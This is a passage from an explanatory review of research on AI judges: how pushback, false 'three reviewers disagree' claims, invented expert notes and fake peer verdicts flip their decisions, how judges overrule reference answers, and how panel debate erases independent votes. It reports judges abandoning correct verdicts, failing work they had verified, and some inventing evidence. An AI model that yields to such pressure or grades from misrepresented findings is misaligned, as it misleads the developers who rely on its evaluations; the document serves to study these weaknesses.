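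These challenges always opposed the judge's verdict. In a second version, the experimenters chose which response to support without regard to the verdict, so about half of the challenges agreed with the judge. The judges changed 19.4% of their verdicts. The share of verdicts for the response that the challenge supported was 51.3% after a neutral request and 49.4% after a challenge, so about as many changes must have gone away from that response as toward it. If the judges had been yielding to the challenger's opinion, nearly all of the changes should have gone toward it. The judges therefore seem to have been partly reacting to being questioned at all. This result is hard to reconcile with the first version, though, in which almost half of the verdicts moved to the response that the challenger wanted.

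Both of these judges are old models. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a preprint that researchers at Meta first posted on 12 August, tested nine newer ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The 14 tasks included judging whether responses were safe, whether comments were toxic and whether AI wrote a text. A flip, which the preprint calls a "wiggle", is any change from the judge's first verdict on yes-or-no tasks, or a change of at least two points on five-point scales.

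The judges faced up to ten rounds of pushback. Four challenges followed a script, and in a fifth condition another model read the conversation and adapted its arguments. The table shows the share of verdicts that differed from the judge's first verdict.

| Challenge | Yes-or-no, round 1 | Yes-or-no, round 10 | Five-point, round 1 | Five-point, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0% | 26.7% | 0.5% | 12.3% |
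| A counterargument | 19.4% | 24.0% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| An expert's authority | 21.5% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 12.7% |
| A false claim that three reviewers disagree | 32.3% | 43.5% | 22.0% | 39.6% |
| A model that adapts its arguments | 30.5% | 54.5% | 10.2% | 44.5% |

The abstract gives higher flip rates, 25% to 71% under scripted pushback and 62% to 91% against the adaptive model. These ranges match the lowest and highest averages across tasks, not the scores of the most and least stable judges. The first range also matches only the most effective script, the false claim about three reviewers, on yes-or-no tasks. The second counts a verdict as flipped if any of three persuading models changed it, whereas the average at round 10 was about half.

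The experimenters had also deliberately chosen borderline items for most tasks. On an ordinary sample from one safety dataset, the four scripts flipped 12% to 20% of verdicts, compared with 18% to 29% on the borderline items. The adaptive model flipped 70% on both. So the scripted results probably overstate how often judges would change their verdicts on everyday material, but persistent and well-aimed arguments may work on easy items too.

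The judges differed a lot in how often they flipped their verdicts. Averaged over all tasks and kinds of pressure, GPT-5 flipped 58% of its verdicts and Grok-4.1 Reasoning flipped 19%. Claude 4.6 Opus had the lowest flip rate of the nine judges, 2%, when the experimenters only repeated the prompt or changed it trivially, but it flipped 44% under sustained pressure. Judges flipped less often on the five-point scale than on yes-or-no verdicts, especially in the first round, but part of that difference arises because a score had to move two points to count as a flip.

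*Jagged Judges* acknowledges that most judges in use today give one verdict and receive no reply. The results matter more for systems that allow appeals, such as a moderation service in which a user's AI model argues that a post should stay up.

### Corrections and new errors

A good AI judge sometimes changes its verdict, because some of its first verdicts are wrong. The important measure is how many changes fix an error and how many create one.

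Dutta and Moharir had human preferences for 86 of their 100 pairs. When the challenge always opposed the verdict, 64% of the flips moved away from the human choice. The judges gave up wrong verdicts slightly more often (54%) than right ones (45%), but most flips were still harmful because 68% of the original verdicts had been right. At those rates, challenging every verdict would lower the share of right verdicts from 68% to about 55%. It would help only a judge that started below about 55%, and choosing between two responses at random would already be right 50% of the time.

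In *Jagged Judges*, 56% to 63% of flips under scripted pressure were new errors, as were 70% of flips against the adaptive model. Corrections significantly outnumbered new errors in only 3 of 60 combinations of dataset, scale and type of pressure. Again, these shares depend on how often the judge was right to begin with. If a judge is right about 60% of the time on a yes-or-no task and flips regardless of the truth, about 60% of its flips will be new errors. Judges could therefore produce the scripted results by responding to pressure without working out whether the challenger is right, even if they aren't especially willing to abandon right answers.

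In Dutta and Moharir's experiment, the judge's stated confidence did not help predict which verdicts would flip, because it was always between 70 and 100 out of 100. Disagreement between judges was more useful, as verdicts flipped 75% of the time on pairs where the two judges had originally disagreed and 43% of the time where they had agreed. In *Jagged Judges*, the size of the majority among the nine judges before any pressure predicted flips better than how consistently a judge repeated its own verdict. The average correlations, ignoring the minus sign, were 0.59 and 0.42.

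### When the judge overrules the reference answer

Judges can also give too little weight to text they are instructed to trust. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) took questions from four datasets and replaced the reference answers with wrong ones. For example, they changed the answer to "Who is Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*?" from Shere Khan to Bing Russell. An answer that names Bing Russell is false but matches the reference, so a judge that grades by the reference should mark it correct.

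The table shows how often three of the 13 judges gave the verdict that the reference required. The results are for general-knowledge questions, with a wrong reference drawn at random from answers of the same type, such as another person's name.

| Reference | Answer | Required verdict | GPT-4o | Qwen-2.5-72B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Matches it | Correct | 94.5% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
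| Original | Matches the swapped one | Incorrect | 98.5% | 88.1% | 97.1% |
| Swapped | Matches the original | Incorrect | 91.7% | 64.6% | 92.6% |
| Swapped | Matches it | Correct | 26.8% | 74.9% | 98.7% |

GPT-4o usually marked a false answer incorrect even when it matched the reference. On science questions, it gave the verdict the reference required in only 14.0% of such cases. Qwen-2.5-72B more often erred by marking a true answer correct when it contradicted the reference. GPT-4o did better when the substituted reference was a plausible mistake instead of a random name, scoring 71.2% on the general-knowledge questions.

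The judges' own knowledge seems to be the cause. When Lee and colleagues replaced the reference with the wrong answer that the judge itself had given to the question, the judges followed it almost as well as the original reference. The judges overruled the reference more often when it named a famous person than an obscure one, and more often on facts that never change than on facts that change quickly.

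Lee and colleagues' results are more encouraging than their description of this problem as a fundamental limitation of AI judges. GPT-5's overall accuracy fell by at most 2.8 points on any dataset. On the general-knowledge questions with random swaps, Qwen-3-30B lost 28.9 points, but the version that reasons before answering lost only 7.2. Size alone did not reliably help, since some larger models did worse than smaller ones from the same family.

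Changing GPT-4o's prompt had mixed results. Telling it to rely only on the reference cut its loss on the same questions from 37.3 to 22.5 points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised its loss on the science questions from 48.7 to 66.2 points when the swaps were random, but reduced it when they were plausible. The experimenters read 50 cases in which the reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in every case the reasoning drew on the model's own knowledge.

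GPT-4o gave up many of its verdicts when a challenger cited imaginary experts, yet it overruled the official reference in most of the cases where a false answer matched it. Judges may accept outside claims when they have no firm view of their own and reject them when they do. Which of two chatbot responses is better is often a matter of taste, while the identity of Mowgli's enemy is a fact the model can recall. That would be consistent with the smaller effect of explanations on easy questions. It would also fit a result from *Jagged Judges*, where verdicts were least stable on whether a text was written by AI, a question that gives the judge little to check. This remains a guess, because no single experiment has compared all of these situations.

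A good judge would ignore an unverified remark that Mowgli's enemy was Bing Russell. But when the same false name is given as the reference answer, ignoring it violates the grading instructions. Lee and colleagues argue that the judge should follow the reference, because its task is to compare the answer with the reference, which may differ from the judge's own knowledge for good reasons. The fact may have changed since the model was trained, or the test may deliberately use an imaginary world. A judge that grades from its own knowledge without reporting it will mark up-to-date answers wrong, and the developer will not know why.

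References sometimes contain mistakes, and whether a judge should trust the reference over its own answer depends on how common those mistakes are. Suppose the judge's answer is right 90% of the time, the reference is right 98% of the time, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the reference is more than five times as likely to be right (0.98 × 0.10 against 0.02 × 0.90). If the reference is right only 80% of the time, perhaps because a model wrote it and nobody checked it, the judge's answer is more than twice as likely to be right. The judge usually can't tell from the prompt how reliable the reference is. A system can avoid forcing the choice by asking the judge to grade strictly by the reference and to report separately any apparent error in it.

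## One judge's verdict shown to another judge

A panel member's opinion can be as hard for the next judge to weigh as an unchecked reference answer. Designers still have a sensible reason to show it, since a remark from a judge that read a chart correctly could help one that misread it. But the remark could just as well come from the judge that misread the chart.

### Wrong statements about an image

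Shu tested the bad case with seven judges that can read images as well as text. They came from seven developers and included GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each judge saw an image, a question and two answers, and picked the answer it considered better. People had already marked one answer as better, so Shu could call each verdict right or wrong.

Before seeing either answer, the judges also replied to a question about the image detail on which the two answers disagreed. In one condition, a judge then read another panel member's reply before choosing between the answers. In another, it read an invented statement that the prompt attributed to a panel member. The table shows how often a wrong statement overturned a verdict that the judge had got right without one.

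| Wrong statement shown | VL-RewardBench | RLAIF-V |
|---|---|---|
| Another judge's genuine mistake | 23.6% of 502 verdicts | 12.5% of 38 verdicts |
| An invented statement | 35.4% of 4,168 verdicts | 33.2% of 500 verdicts |

Each judge abandoned between 17.1% and 47.9% of its correct verdicts after seeing an invented statement. On VL-RewardBench, the larger dataset, invented wrong statements lowered accuracy by 20.3 percentage points, but checking each statement against the other judges' blind votes prevented most of that loss.

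The content of the quoted statements affected the verdicts. When judges read genuine peer statements, the statements shown with verdicts they kept were correct 18.9 percentage points more often than those shown with verdicts they overturned (95% interval 12.4 to 25.9). Some verdicts would have flipped by chance, but chance flips would not depend on whether the quoted statement was correct.

The results in the table can't show that lies are more persuasive than honest mistakes. A judge sees only a statement's text, not whether somebody made it up, and the two sets of statements differ in length, style, level of detail and kind of mistake. They also cover different items, because a genuine wrong statement exists only where a panel member made a mistake. An image that misled one judge may be unusual in other ways too. A matched comparison would need both kinds of wrong statement about the same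 items, with similar length, detail and mistakes.

For this reason, Shu treats the ratio between the two rates, about 1.5 over both datasets, as a difference between these particular sets of statements. The ratio for RLAIF-V is also very uncertain (95% interval 1.05 to 6.86), since 12.5% of 38 verdicts is only about five. Honest mistakes alone overturned nearly a quarter of the correct verdicts on the larger dataset, which may matter more than the ratio to someone designing a panel.

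Relabelling a judge's own statement as a peer's made almost no difference. Across 4,212 initially correct verdicts, the peer label changed the share overturned by −0.17 percentage points (95% interval −0.68 to 0.35). A judge that reads its own notes can therefore repeat its own mistake about as easily as it adopts another judge's. But this control compared only two labels, and other experiments have found that the claimed source of a statement can matter.

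### Judges that can check for themselves

Judges with software tools can check a remark more thoroughly than judges that only read. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) had four such judges decide whether an AI agent, a model that acts through software, had completed a task. The judges could read the full record of the agent's actions, run code, query databases and open files. For each item, the experimenters took the majority of three verdicts without a note, then the majority of three with a note claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion.

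When shown the note, judges reversed up to 40% of their correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed 18% across all five datasets. In one case, a judge without the note confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had arrived at their destination and passed the agent's work. With the note, it again confirmed that all the rows had arrived, but failed the work.

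A group of three models compared the runs with and without the note. In most of the two Claude judges' harmful flips (67% for Sonnet 4.6 and 75% for Opus 4.7), the group found that the judge had investigated about as much as it had without the note and reached the right conclusion, but then gave the note's verdict. The two open judges, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B, more often stopped investigating too early or made up evidence.

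The Claude judges also flipped more often when they took more steps to investigate, though the correlations were weak (0.21 and 0.23). The extra steps may not have caused the flips, since hard items probably take longer to investigate and leave a judge less sure of its verdict. For the open judges, the correlations were negative.

In a further test, Brown and colleagues varied the note and asked Sonnet 4.6 which kinds of error it saw in an agent's failed work. Claiming that an error was present affected the judge's answers much more than asking it to check for that error. Claims that used "definitely" had more effect than claims that used "might". The effect was largest when the note named a domain expert as its source and smallest, though still substantial, when it named an earlier AI judge. A note that named a source without claiming anything had about the same effect as an unrelated note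 of the same length. So it is probably fairly safe for a system to tell a judge that "Judge 2 has reviewed this work", but not to pass along Judge 2's conclusion.

*Belief in Authority* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in conversation. Two copies of GPT-4o discussed which of two texts was better, one as a member of the general public and the other in a role such as "judge" or "expert". The copy playing the member of the public moved toward the other's initial verdict when that verdict favoured one text, and away from it when the verdict was a tie. Choi and colleagues take this as evidence that an authority is persuasive only when it takes a clear position. But the results would look much the same if GPT-4o simply became more willing to pick a side as a conversation went on.

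Newer models can still react to a peer's unsupported objection. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) tested models on an auditor's task of estimating a figure in a company's accounts. A peer's objection changed at least some estimates in 11 of 12 model settings, all except GPT-6 Astra, and significantly shifted the average in seven. The models were more careful about people with something to gain. When the company's finance chief pushed for management's figure, the GPT-6 settings, Opus and Sonnet never lowered their estimates. Another judge has no obvious stake in the outcome, so this caution may give little protection inside a panel.

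### Judges that react in opposite directions

The experiments so far suggest that judges move toward whatever other judges say. Scores don't always follow that pattern. From their blind and informed scores, Guerra and colleagues estimated each judge's reaction to the six peers as one number, γ (gamma):

rating tendency = α × (θ − β) + γ × d

Here θ is the quality of the answer, β is the judge's severity, and α is how sharply the judge separates good answers from bad ones. The last term applies only to informed scoring. The experimenters set d to +1 when all six peers were correct, −1 when all six were wrong, and 0 when they were evenly split. A positive γ means the judge tends to rate an answer higher when it sees correct peers and lower when it sees wrong ones, and a negative γ means the reverse.

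| Judge | γ on TruthfulQA | γ on MMLU-Pro | γ on ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +0.64 | +0.32 | +0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.01 | +0.26 | +0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.24 | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.33 | −0.04 | −0.45 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.17 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4o | −0.10 | not tested | not tested |

To see what these numbers mean, suppose a judge has a 60% chance of giving an answer at least 4 out of 5 in blind scoring. Mistral's value on TruthfulQA is +0.637 before rounding, which multiplies the odds of such a rating by 1.89 when the peers are correct and divides them by 1.89 when the peers are wrong. The chance becomes 74% with six correct peers in view and 44% with six wrong ones. GPT-4o's value, −0.096, has a much smaller effect. Its chance would be 58% with correct peers and 62% with wrong ones. (The values for the two OpenAI judges come from separate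 calculations, so their sizes are only roughly comparable with the others.)

Averaging over judges can hide these effects. On TruthfulQA, three of the four open judges reacted clearly to the peers' accuracy, but the average γ across all four is just +0.02. A developer who looked only at the average would conclude that the peers' accuracy made no difference to the scores. The reaction also depends on the questions. Qwen's γ is near zero on TruthfulQA and +0.46 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

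A judge with a γ of zero may still have reacted to its peers, because γ measures only the difference between seeing correct peers and seeing wrong ones. If the judge lowered every rating by the same amount whenever it saw its peers' opinions, γ would still be zero.

γ also does not measure conformity, because its calculation ignores whether the answer agreed with the peers. Suppose a judge favours answers that agree with the peers it can see. After six wrong peers, most answers on TruthfulQA still did not support the wrong claim, so this judge would lower most of its ratings. After six correct peers, most answers would presumably agree with them, so it would raise most of its ratings. A conforming judge would therefore have a positive γ, as Mistral does, and conformity would not explain the negative values. A mediocre answer may look better next to six false statements than next to six true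 ones, but this is only a guess.

Peers also affect the final score by changing the answer itself. Six wrong peers raised the average estimated support for the wrong claim from 14.2% to 32.6% on TruthfulQA, from 14.3% to 32.5% on MMLU-Pro, and from 14.6% to 35.0% on ARC-Challenge. On TruthfulQA, support averaged 39.7% when one of the six wrong peers had a title such as "team leader", compared with 25.5% when none did. Correct peers had a smaller effect, lowering support to 9.0% on TruthfulQA and by less than a percentage point on the other two sets.

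The two effects can add up or partly cancel. Suppose a developer wants to know how much a system's answers suffer when its peers are wrong, and lets the judge read what those peers wrote. Mistral would score the affected answers even lower, making the damage look worse than it was, while Gemma would score them higher and hide some of the damage. Two developers could test the same system and disagree about whether discussion harms it, just because they chose different judges.

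The peers in this experiment were invented people who gave opinions without reasons, and a real discussion with reasons might affect the judges differently. The peers also added to the disagreement among judges that already agreed poorly in blind scoring. The four open judges' blind scores had an agreement of 0.235 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

### A vote that made the errors worse

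A majority vote can cancel one judge's odd reaction if the other judges react differently. *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, 2026) tested what happens when every member of a panel reads the same wrong message before voting. Six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters judged whether content was safe. The content came from six datasets, with 200 items each, and included questions to chatbots, chatbot replies, conversations and descriptions of everyday actions.

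Each judge first gave a verdict alone, then judged the same item again after reading six short lines from supposed peers. The experimenters wrote these lines, and no judge saw another panel member's real vote. In the main condition, all six peers chose the wrong label and gave no reasons. In the control condition, all six abstained. The panel flagged an item as unsafe when at least four of its six members did. The table shows how often the judges and the panel flagged harmless content.

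| What the judges saw | Average judge | Panel, predicted from independent errors | Panel, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No peers | 36.4% | 8.6% | 21.6% |
| Six peers who abstained | 56.5% | 43.9% | 43.0% |
| Six peers who said "unsafe" | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |

When the peers were wrong, the panel flagged all 1,483 harmless cases (counting repeated runs of the same items), including the question "What's the best way to gut a fish?" The panel made fewer false alarms than its average member when the peers abstained, but more when the peers were wrong.

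The arithmetic of voting explains the reversal. Suppose each of the six judges wrongly flags a harmless item with probability p, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least four of them flag it is

15p⁴(1 − p)² + 6p⁵(1 − p) + p⁶

If each judge has a 36% chance of wrongly flagging the item, the panel flags it only 13% of the time, because four judges rarely make the same mistake at once. If each judge's chance is 87.5%, the panel flags it 97% of the time, because three judges rarely resist the message, which is the number needed to prevent a flag. The vote reduces errors when each judge's chance of error is below about 65% and increases them when it is higher.

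The real judges had different error rates, and the predictions in the table allow for that. On three of the datasets, Hu and Qu report how often each judge switched to "unsafe" when the message favored that verdict. Four of the judges did so at least 99% of the time, although Gemma-2-9B had only 24 such cases. A fifth, OLMo-2-7B, already called everything unsafe after the abstentions. Qwen2.5-32B switched only 10.5% of the time, but the panel already had the four votes required.

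So the damage happened before the vote. Correlated errors often weaken panels, as they did here when the judges worked alone (21.6% false alarms instead of the predicted 8.6%), but this failure could have happened without them. Adding models from more developers would have helped only if those models were harder to sway.

On harmful content, the vote reduced the effect of wrong peer verdicts. Peers who wrongly called such content safe raised the average judge's rate of missed harm from 8.2% to 22.1%, but the panel's rate rose only from 6.3% to 7.7%. On the three datasets with separate figures, Qwen2.5-7B switched to "safe" in 95.6% of the cases where the message pushed it that way, and no other judge did so in more than 18.4%. The panel's verdict requires four votes, so Qwen2.5-7B could not decide it alone.

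Overall, the judges followed 75.3% of pushes toward "unsafe" and 16.8% of pushes toward "safe". The two percentages come from different mixtures of items and judges, so the gap is specific to this panel. But Brown and colleagues found the same tendency in judges with tools. On four of their five datasets, false notes claiming failure overturned more correct verdicts than false notes claiming success.

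Were the judges wrong to give way? Six colleagues who all call something unsafe would be strong evidence if they had worked independently, and the judges had no way of knowing that these six were invented. Some movement was therefore reasonable. But two results are hard to explain as a sensible weighing of evidence. An abstention says nothing about an item, yet the average judge flagged 20 percentage points more harmless content after six abstentions and a second request than it did alone. The judges also flipped 85.7% of the harmless items that they had first given a severity of 0 out of 10, and only 65.0% of those they had scored higher. Clear cases should have been harder to overturn. (Part of that difference could arise because some judges give more zeros than others.)

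One wrong peer can be enough to sway a judge. After one peer said "unsafe", Qwen2.5-7B changed its verdict on 29% of the harmless items it had first judged safe, compared with 6% when no peer took a position. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 44% to 78%. Gemma-2-9B never followed six ordinary peers who called harmful content safe, but it reversed 32.7% of its correct verdicts when a single claimed authority, a "senior reviewer", called the content safe.

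These were all small or fairly old models. Hu and Qu also ran the main test on four OpenAI models, with up to 40 harmless items from each of three datasets:

| Model | Harmless items flipped to "unsafe", by dataset |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78% to 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 8% to 20% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12% to 58% |

When the peers abstained, all four models flipped fewer than 10% of the items. The newest model was less resistant than the one before it on two of the three datasets, so developers can't assume that a later release will be harder to sway. Peer labels can also sway a panel without being consistently wrong. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), experimenters drew the peer verdicts at random, and 89.5% of the judges' flips went toward the majority.

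### When another judge's statement helps

All of these experiments concentrate on wrong statements, but real peers are often right. In Shu's experiment, genuine peer statements, both right and wrong, corrected 44.6% of the judges' wrong verdicts. Picking at random would have corrected half, because there were only two answers to choose from. The statements also changed some right verdicts into wrong ones. Overall, accuracy rose by 1.05 points, with a 95% interval from −0.66 to 2.78, so genuine peer statements may have helped a little, done nothing or done slight harm.

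Seeing peers' answers may mislead a model more readily than it corrects one. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tested four small models on answering multiple-choice questions, not on judging other models' work. Each model answered, saw six peers' choices and answered again. When the peers were split between right and wrong choices, the models fixed 32.7% of their wrong answers and abandoned 15.6% of their right ones. Six correct peers raised the share of wrong answers fixed to 51.5%, while six wrong peers raised the share of right answers abandoned to 62.9%.

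The true gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Qu and colleagues point out that the questions a model first got wrong are likely to be harder, which makes it difficult for anybody to help. The baseline also favoured the correct answer, because three of its six peers chose it and the other three each chose a different wrong one. That left six correct peers less room to improve on the baseline and six wrong peers more room to make the results worse. Qwen2.5-7B showed little gap, following its peers almost every time, whether they were right (98.2%) or wrong (95.5%).

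Brown and colleagues found the opposite pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could check the work with tools. When the note disagreed with its first verdict, the judge corrected 30% of its wrong verdicts and abandoned 18% of its correct ones. Only about a third of the corrections they examined came from better investigation, such as a check that the judge had skipped the first time.

Whether showing a judge someone else's verdict improves its accuracy depends on how accurate both of them are. Suppose the judge and the notes it sees are each right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Suppose also that the judge changes its verdict only when a note opposes it, and does so at Sonnet's rates. A correct note will then oppose a wrong verdict on 16% of items, and a wrong note will oppose a correct verdict on another 16%. The judge corrects its verdict on 30% of the first group and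 switches to a wrong one on 18% of the second, so its accuracy rises by 1.9 points.

If the notes are right only 60% of the time, accuracy falls by 2.2 points instead. They have to be right about 71% of the time to leave accuracy unchanged. Sonnet's rates come from notes that cited a domain expert, so a note from another AI judge would probably have less effect, whether it was right or wrong.

The benefit is smaller when the judge and the notes are wrong on the same items. Suppose each is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 4% of items and the gain is 1.9 points. If both are wrong on 10% of items, the gain falls to 1.2 points. Judges often share mistakes, which may be one reason every debate among small judges in *SLMJury* (2026) scored 0.69% to 3.29% below its strongest member working alone.

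## Debate among judges and the loss of independent votes

Voting helps a panel because judges who are right can outvote a judge who is wrong. It fails when most of the judges make the same mistake, which can happen even when they never see each other's verdicts.

### What a majority vote can add

Suppose seven judges each give the right verdict on 75% of items, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever at least four of them are right, which has a probability of

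35(0.75)⁴(0.25)³ + 21(0.75)⁵(0.25)² + 7(0.75)⁶(0.25) + (0.75)⁷ ≈ 0.93

The four terms are the chances of exactly four, five, six and seven right verdicts. They add up to about a 93% chance that the panel is right, although each member is right only 75% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved in 1785 that if voters are each right more than half the time and err independently, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as their number grows. But if the seven members are copies of one judge and always vote alike, the panel is right only 75% of the time, because the others never outvote a member's mistake.

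Real panels fall between these extremes. The effective number of judges is how many fully independent judges would carry as much information as the actual panel:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err on the same items. The formula comes from the variance of an average. The average of n independent verdicts has 1/n of the variance of a single verdict, and correlation raises that fraction to (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. If nine judges are equivalent to two independent ones, r must be about 0.44. At that correlation, no number of judges is equivalent to more than 1/0.44, or about 2.3, independent ones.

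The effective number of judges does not determine how accurate a majority vote will be. Seven judges who are each right 75% of the time, and whose errors have a correlation of 0.43, are worth about two independent judges. If they vote as copies of one judge on 43% of items and independently on the rest, the majority is right 85% of the time. But if two thirds of the items are easy, with each judge right on 95% of them, and the other third are misleading, with each judge right on only 35%, the majority is right 73% of the time. That is worse than one judge alone, although each judge's accuracy and the correlation are the same as before. The vote lowers accuracy on the misleading items because most judges are usually wrong about them.

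### Nine judges worth about two

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation in a real panel of nine judges from seven developers. The panel included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kohli used the formula above, with r averaged over all 36 pairs of judges. In two datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In AlphaNLI they chose the more plausible of two hypotheses. A hundred people had labelled each item in these three datasets, and the most common label counted as right. In RewardBench the judges chose the better of two responses.

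| Dataset | Average correlation of errors | Effective number | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel clearly lost to its best member on three of the four datasets and tied with it on MNLI. This comparison is a little unfair to panels, because Kohli needed the right answers to identify the best judge. A developer who doesn't know which judge is best may still gain from a vote. On MNLI, the panel scored 4.5 points above the nine judges' average of 67.5%.

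Agreement among the judges was also weaker evidence of correctness than it seemed. All nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02%.

Choosing judges from different developers hardly helped. Pairs from the same developer had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for other pairs. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers and had a correlation of 0.60. Step-by-step reasoning raised the average correlation on MNLI to 0.456. Kohli also tried weighting the votes, in one case by each judge's measured accuracy, but the stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's result and the result predicted for independent judges.

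Ambiguous items explain only a small part of this result. If 55 of 100 people choose one label, nine judges that choose the other all count as wrong, although their choice may be reasonable. Kohli therefore looked separately at the 179 MNLI items on which at least 80% of people agreed, and the panel was still worth only 2.67 judges there.

Small models show the same pattern. *SLMJury* tested every possible three-judge panel from its five best judges. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge.

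Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had more success with weighting in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*. They tested 18 models from six families for shared errors. One of their two measures counted joint failures on easy questions most heavily, since any two models may fail on a hard one. They then gave less weight to judges whose errors overlapped with those of the other judges or of the model under test. This raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points over a majority vote. But their weights also favoured judges that had been more accurate on a separate set of questions, so the correction for shared errors may not account for the whole gain.

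### Seven judges before and after a debate

Kohli's judges all voted blind. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* examines what happens to a panel's disagreements during a debate. Seven judges from seven developers, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku and Qwen3-max, decided whether 600 computer programs written by other models were correct. The experimenter determined which programs were correct by running each on a full set of tests.

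The judges first voted without seeing one another's verdicts. In each of three further rounds, each judge saw its six peers' anonymized verdicts from the previous round, with up to 400 characters of each peer's reasoning, and voted again. The main results cover the 291 programs for which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round. These programs were easier than the rest.

| Stage | Programs with a unanimous verdict | Programs with a 4–3 vote | Verdicts changed since the previous stage |
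|---|---|---|---|
| Blind vote | 39.5% | 10 | |
| After round 1 | 95.2% | 2 | 11.8% |
| After round 2 | 98.6% | 0 | 0.7% |
| After round 3 | 99.3% | 0 | 0.1% |

Nearly all of the disagreement disappeared in the first round, but the majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%. The debate corrected the majority's verdict on two programs and made no correct verdict wrong. By the end, the seven judges almost always voted alike, so their votes gave little more information than a single judge's vote.

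The debate also eliminated the split votes that could have warned of errors. In the blind vote, the majority was wrong on 24 programs, and on 16 of these at least one judge dissented. A developer who checked every split verdict by hand would have found those 16 errors. After round 3, the majority was wrong on 22 programs, and all 22 verdicts were unanimous.

The average judge did improve, though. The majority was right on 160 of the 176 programs where the blind vote was split, so most of the dissenters were wrong, and most of the judges that joined the majority moved to the right verdict. The panel gained almost nothing from this because the majority had already outvoted the dissenters.

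In the first round, 96.3% of flips went toward the majority of the peers that the judge was shown (this figure covers a slightly larger set of 323 programs). There were only two possible verdicts, so a judge could flip toward the majority only if it had disagreed with it. The figure therefore means that nearly all the judges that flipped had disagreed with most of their peers. This isn't strong evidence of conformity, because a judge could have flipped after seeing the majority, but also after reading a good argument or looking at the code again and noticing its own mistake.

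### What the controls explain

To separate these explanations, the experimenter repeated the first round under three other conditions, starting from the same blind votes. In one, each judge took a second careful look at the program without any information about its peers. In another, each judge saw random verdicts with stock justifications that did not refer to the program. In the third, each judge saw its peers' real verdicts without their reasons. The comparison covers 280 programs with readable verdicts in every condition.

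| Condition | Unanimous programs, out of 280 | Share of the full debate's increase |
|---|---|---|
| Blind vote | 121 | |
| Second look, no peers | 234 | 79.6% |
| Random verdicts | 219 | 69.0% |
| Real verdicts, no reasons | 251 | 91.5% |
| Full debate | 263 | 100% |

The second look alone produced most of the increase, which weakens any purely social explanation. Judges can converge without knowing what the others think, perhaps because some first verdicts were hasty. Hu and Qu's safety judges also changed many verdicts after six peers had abstained. But the second-look control doesn't show how much of the convergence in the real debate came from the second look. A judge that would have changed its verdict on a second look might have changed it in the debate because of the majority instead.

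Showing judges their peers' real verdicts without reasons made the votes on another 17 programs unanimous, so seeing the verdicts probably had some effect of its own. Adding the reasons made the votes on 12 more unanimous, an increase of 4.3 percentage points (95% interval 0.7 to 8.1). Persuasion may not explain even that small increase, since the reasons also made the prompt longer. But each judge saw only the first 400 characters of each explanation, and full explanations might have persuaded more judges.

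Judges were unanimous less often when they saw random verdicts than when they saw no peer verdicts. The random verdicts seem to have kept some judges from converging, which suggests that judges respond even to verdicts that carry no information. The earlier finding that 89.5% of flips went toward the random majority is weaker evidence. Each random verdict had an 82% chance of being "correct", to match the judges' real verdicts, so about 99% of the majorities among six such verdicts (excluding ties) would be for "correct". The 89.5% therefore mostly shows that judges changed from "incorrect" to "correct", and many might have done so on a second look without any peers. A stronger test would show judges as many majorities for "incorrect" as for "correct".

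The seven judges differed widely in how often they changed their verdicts. GLM-5-Turbo changed 0.7% of its verdicts after seeing real peers, while Doubao-Seed-1.6 changed 26.1%. The judges ranked in almost the same order with random peers (rank correlation 0.99), so some may just change verdicts more often, whatever their peers write.

The loss of disagreement recurred in two more runs of the first round, after which the judges were unanimous on 94.0% to 95.3% of programs. On 141 mathematics problems, one round of debate raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 73.8% to 97.2%, and the number of unanimous wrong verdicts rose from one to seven.

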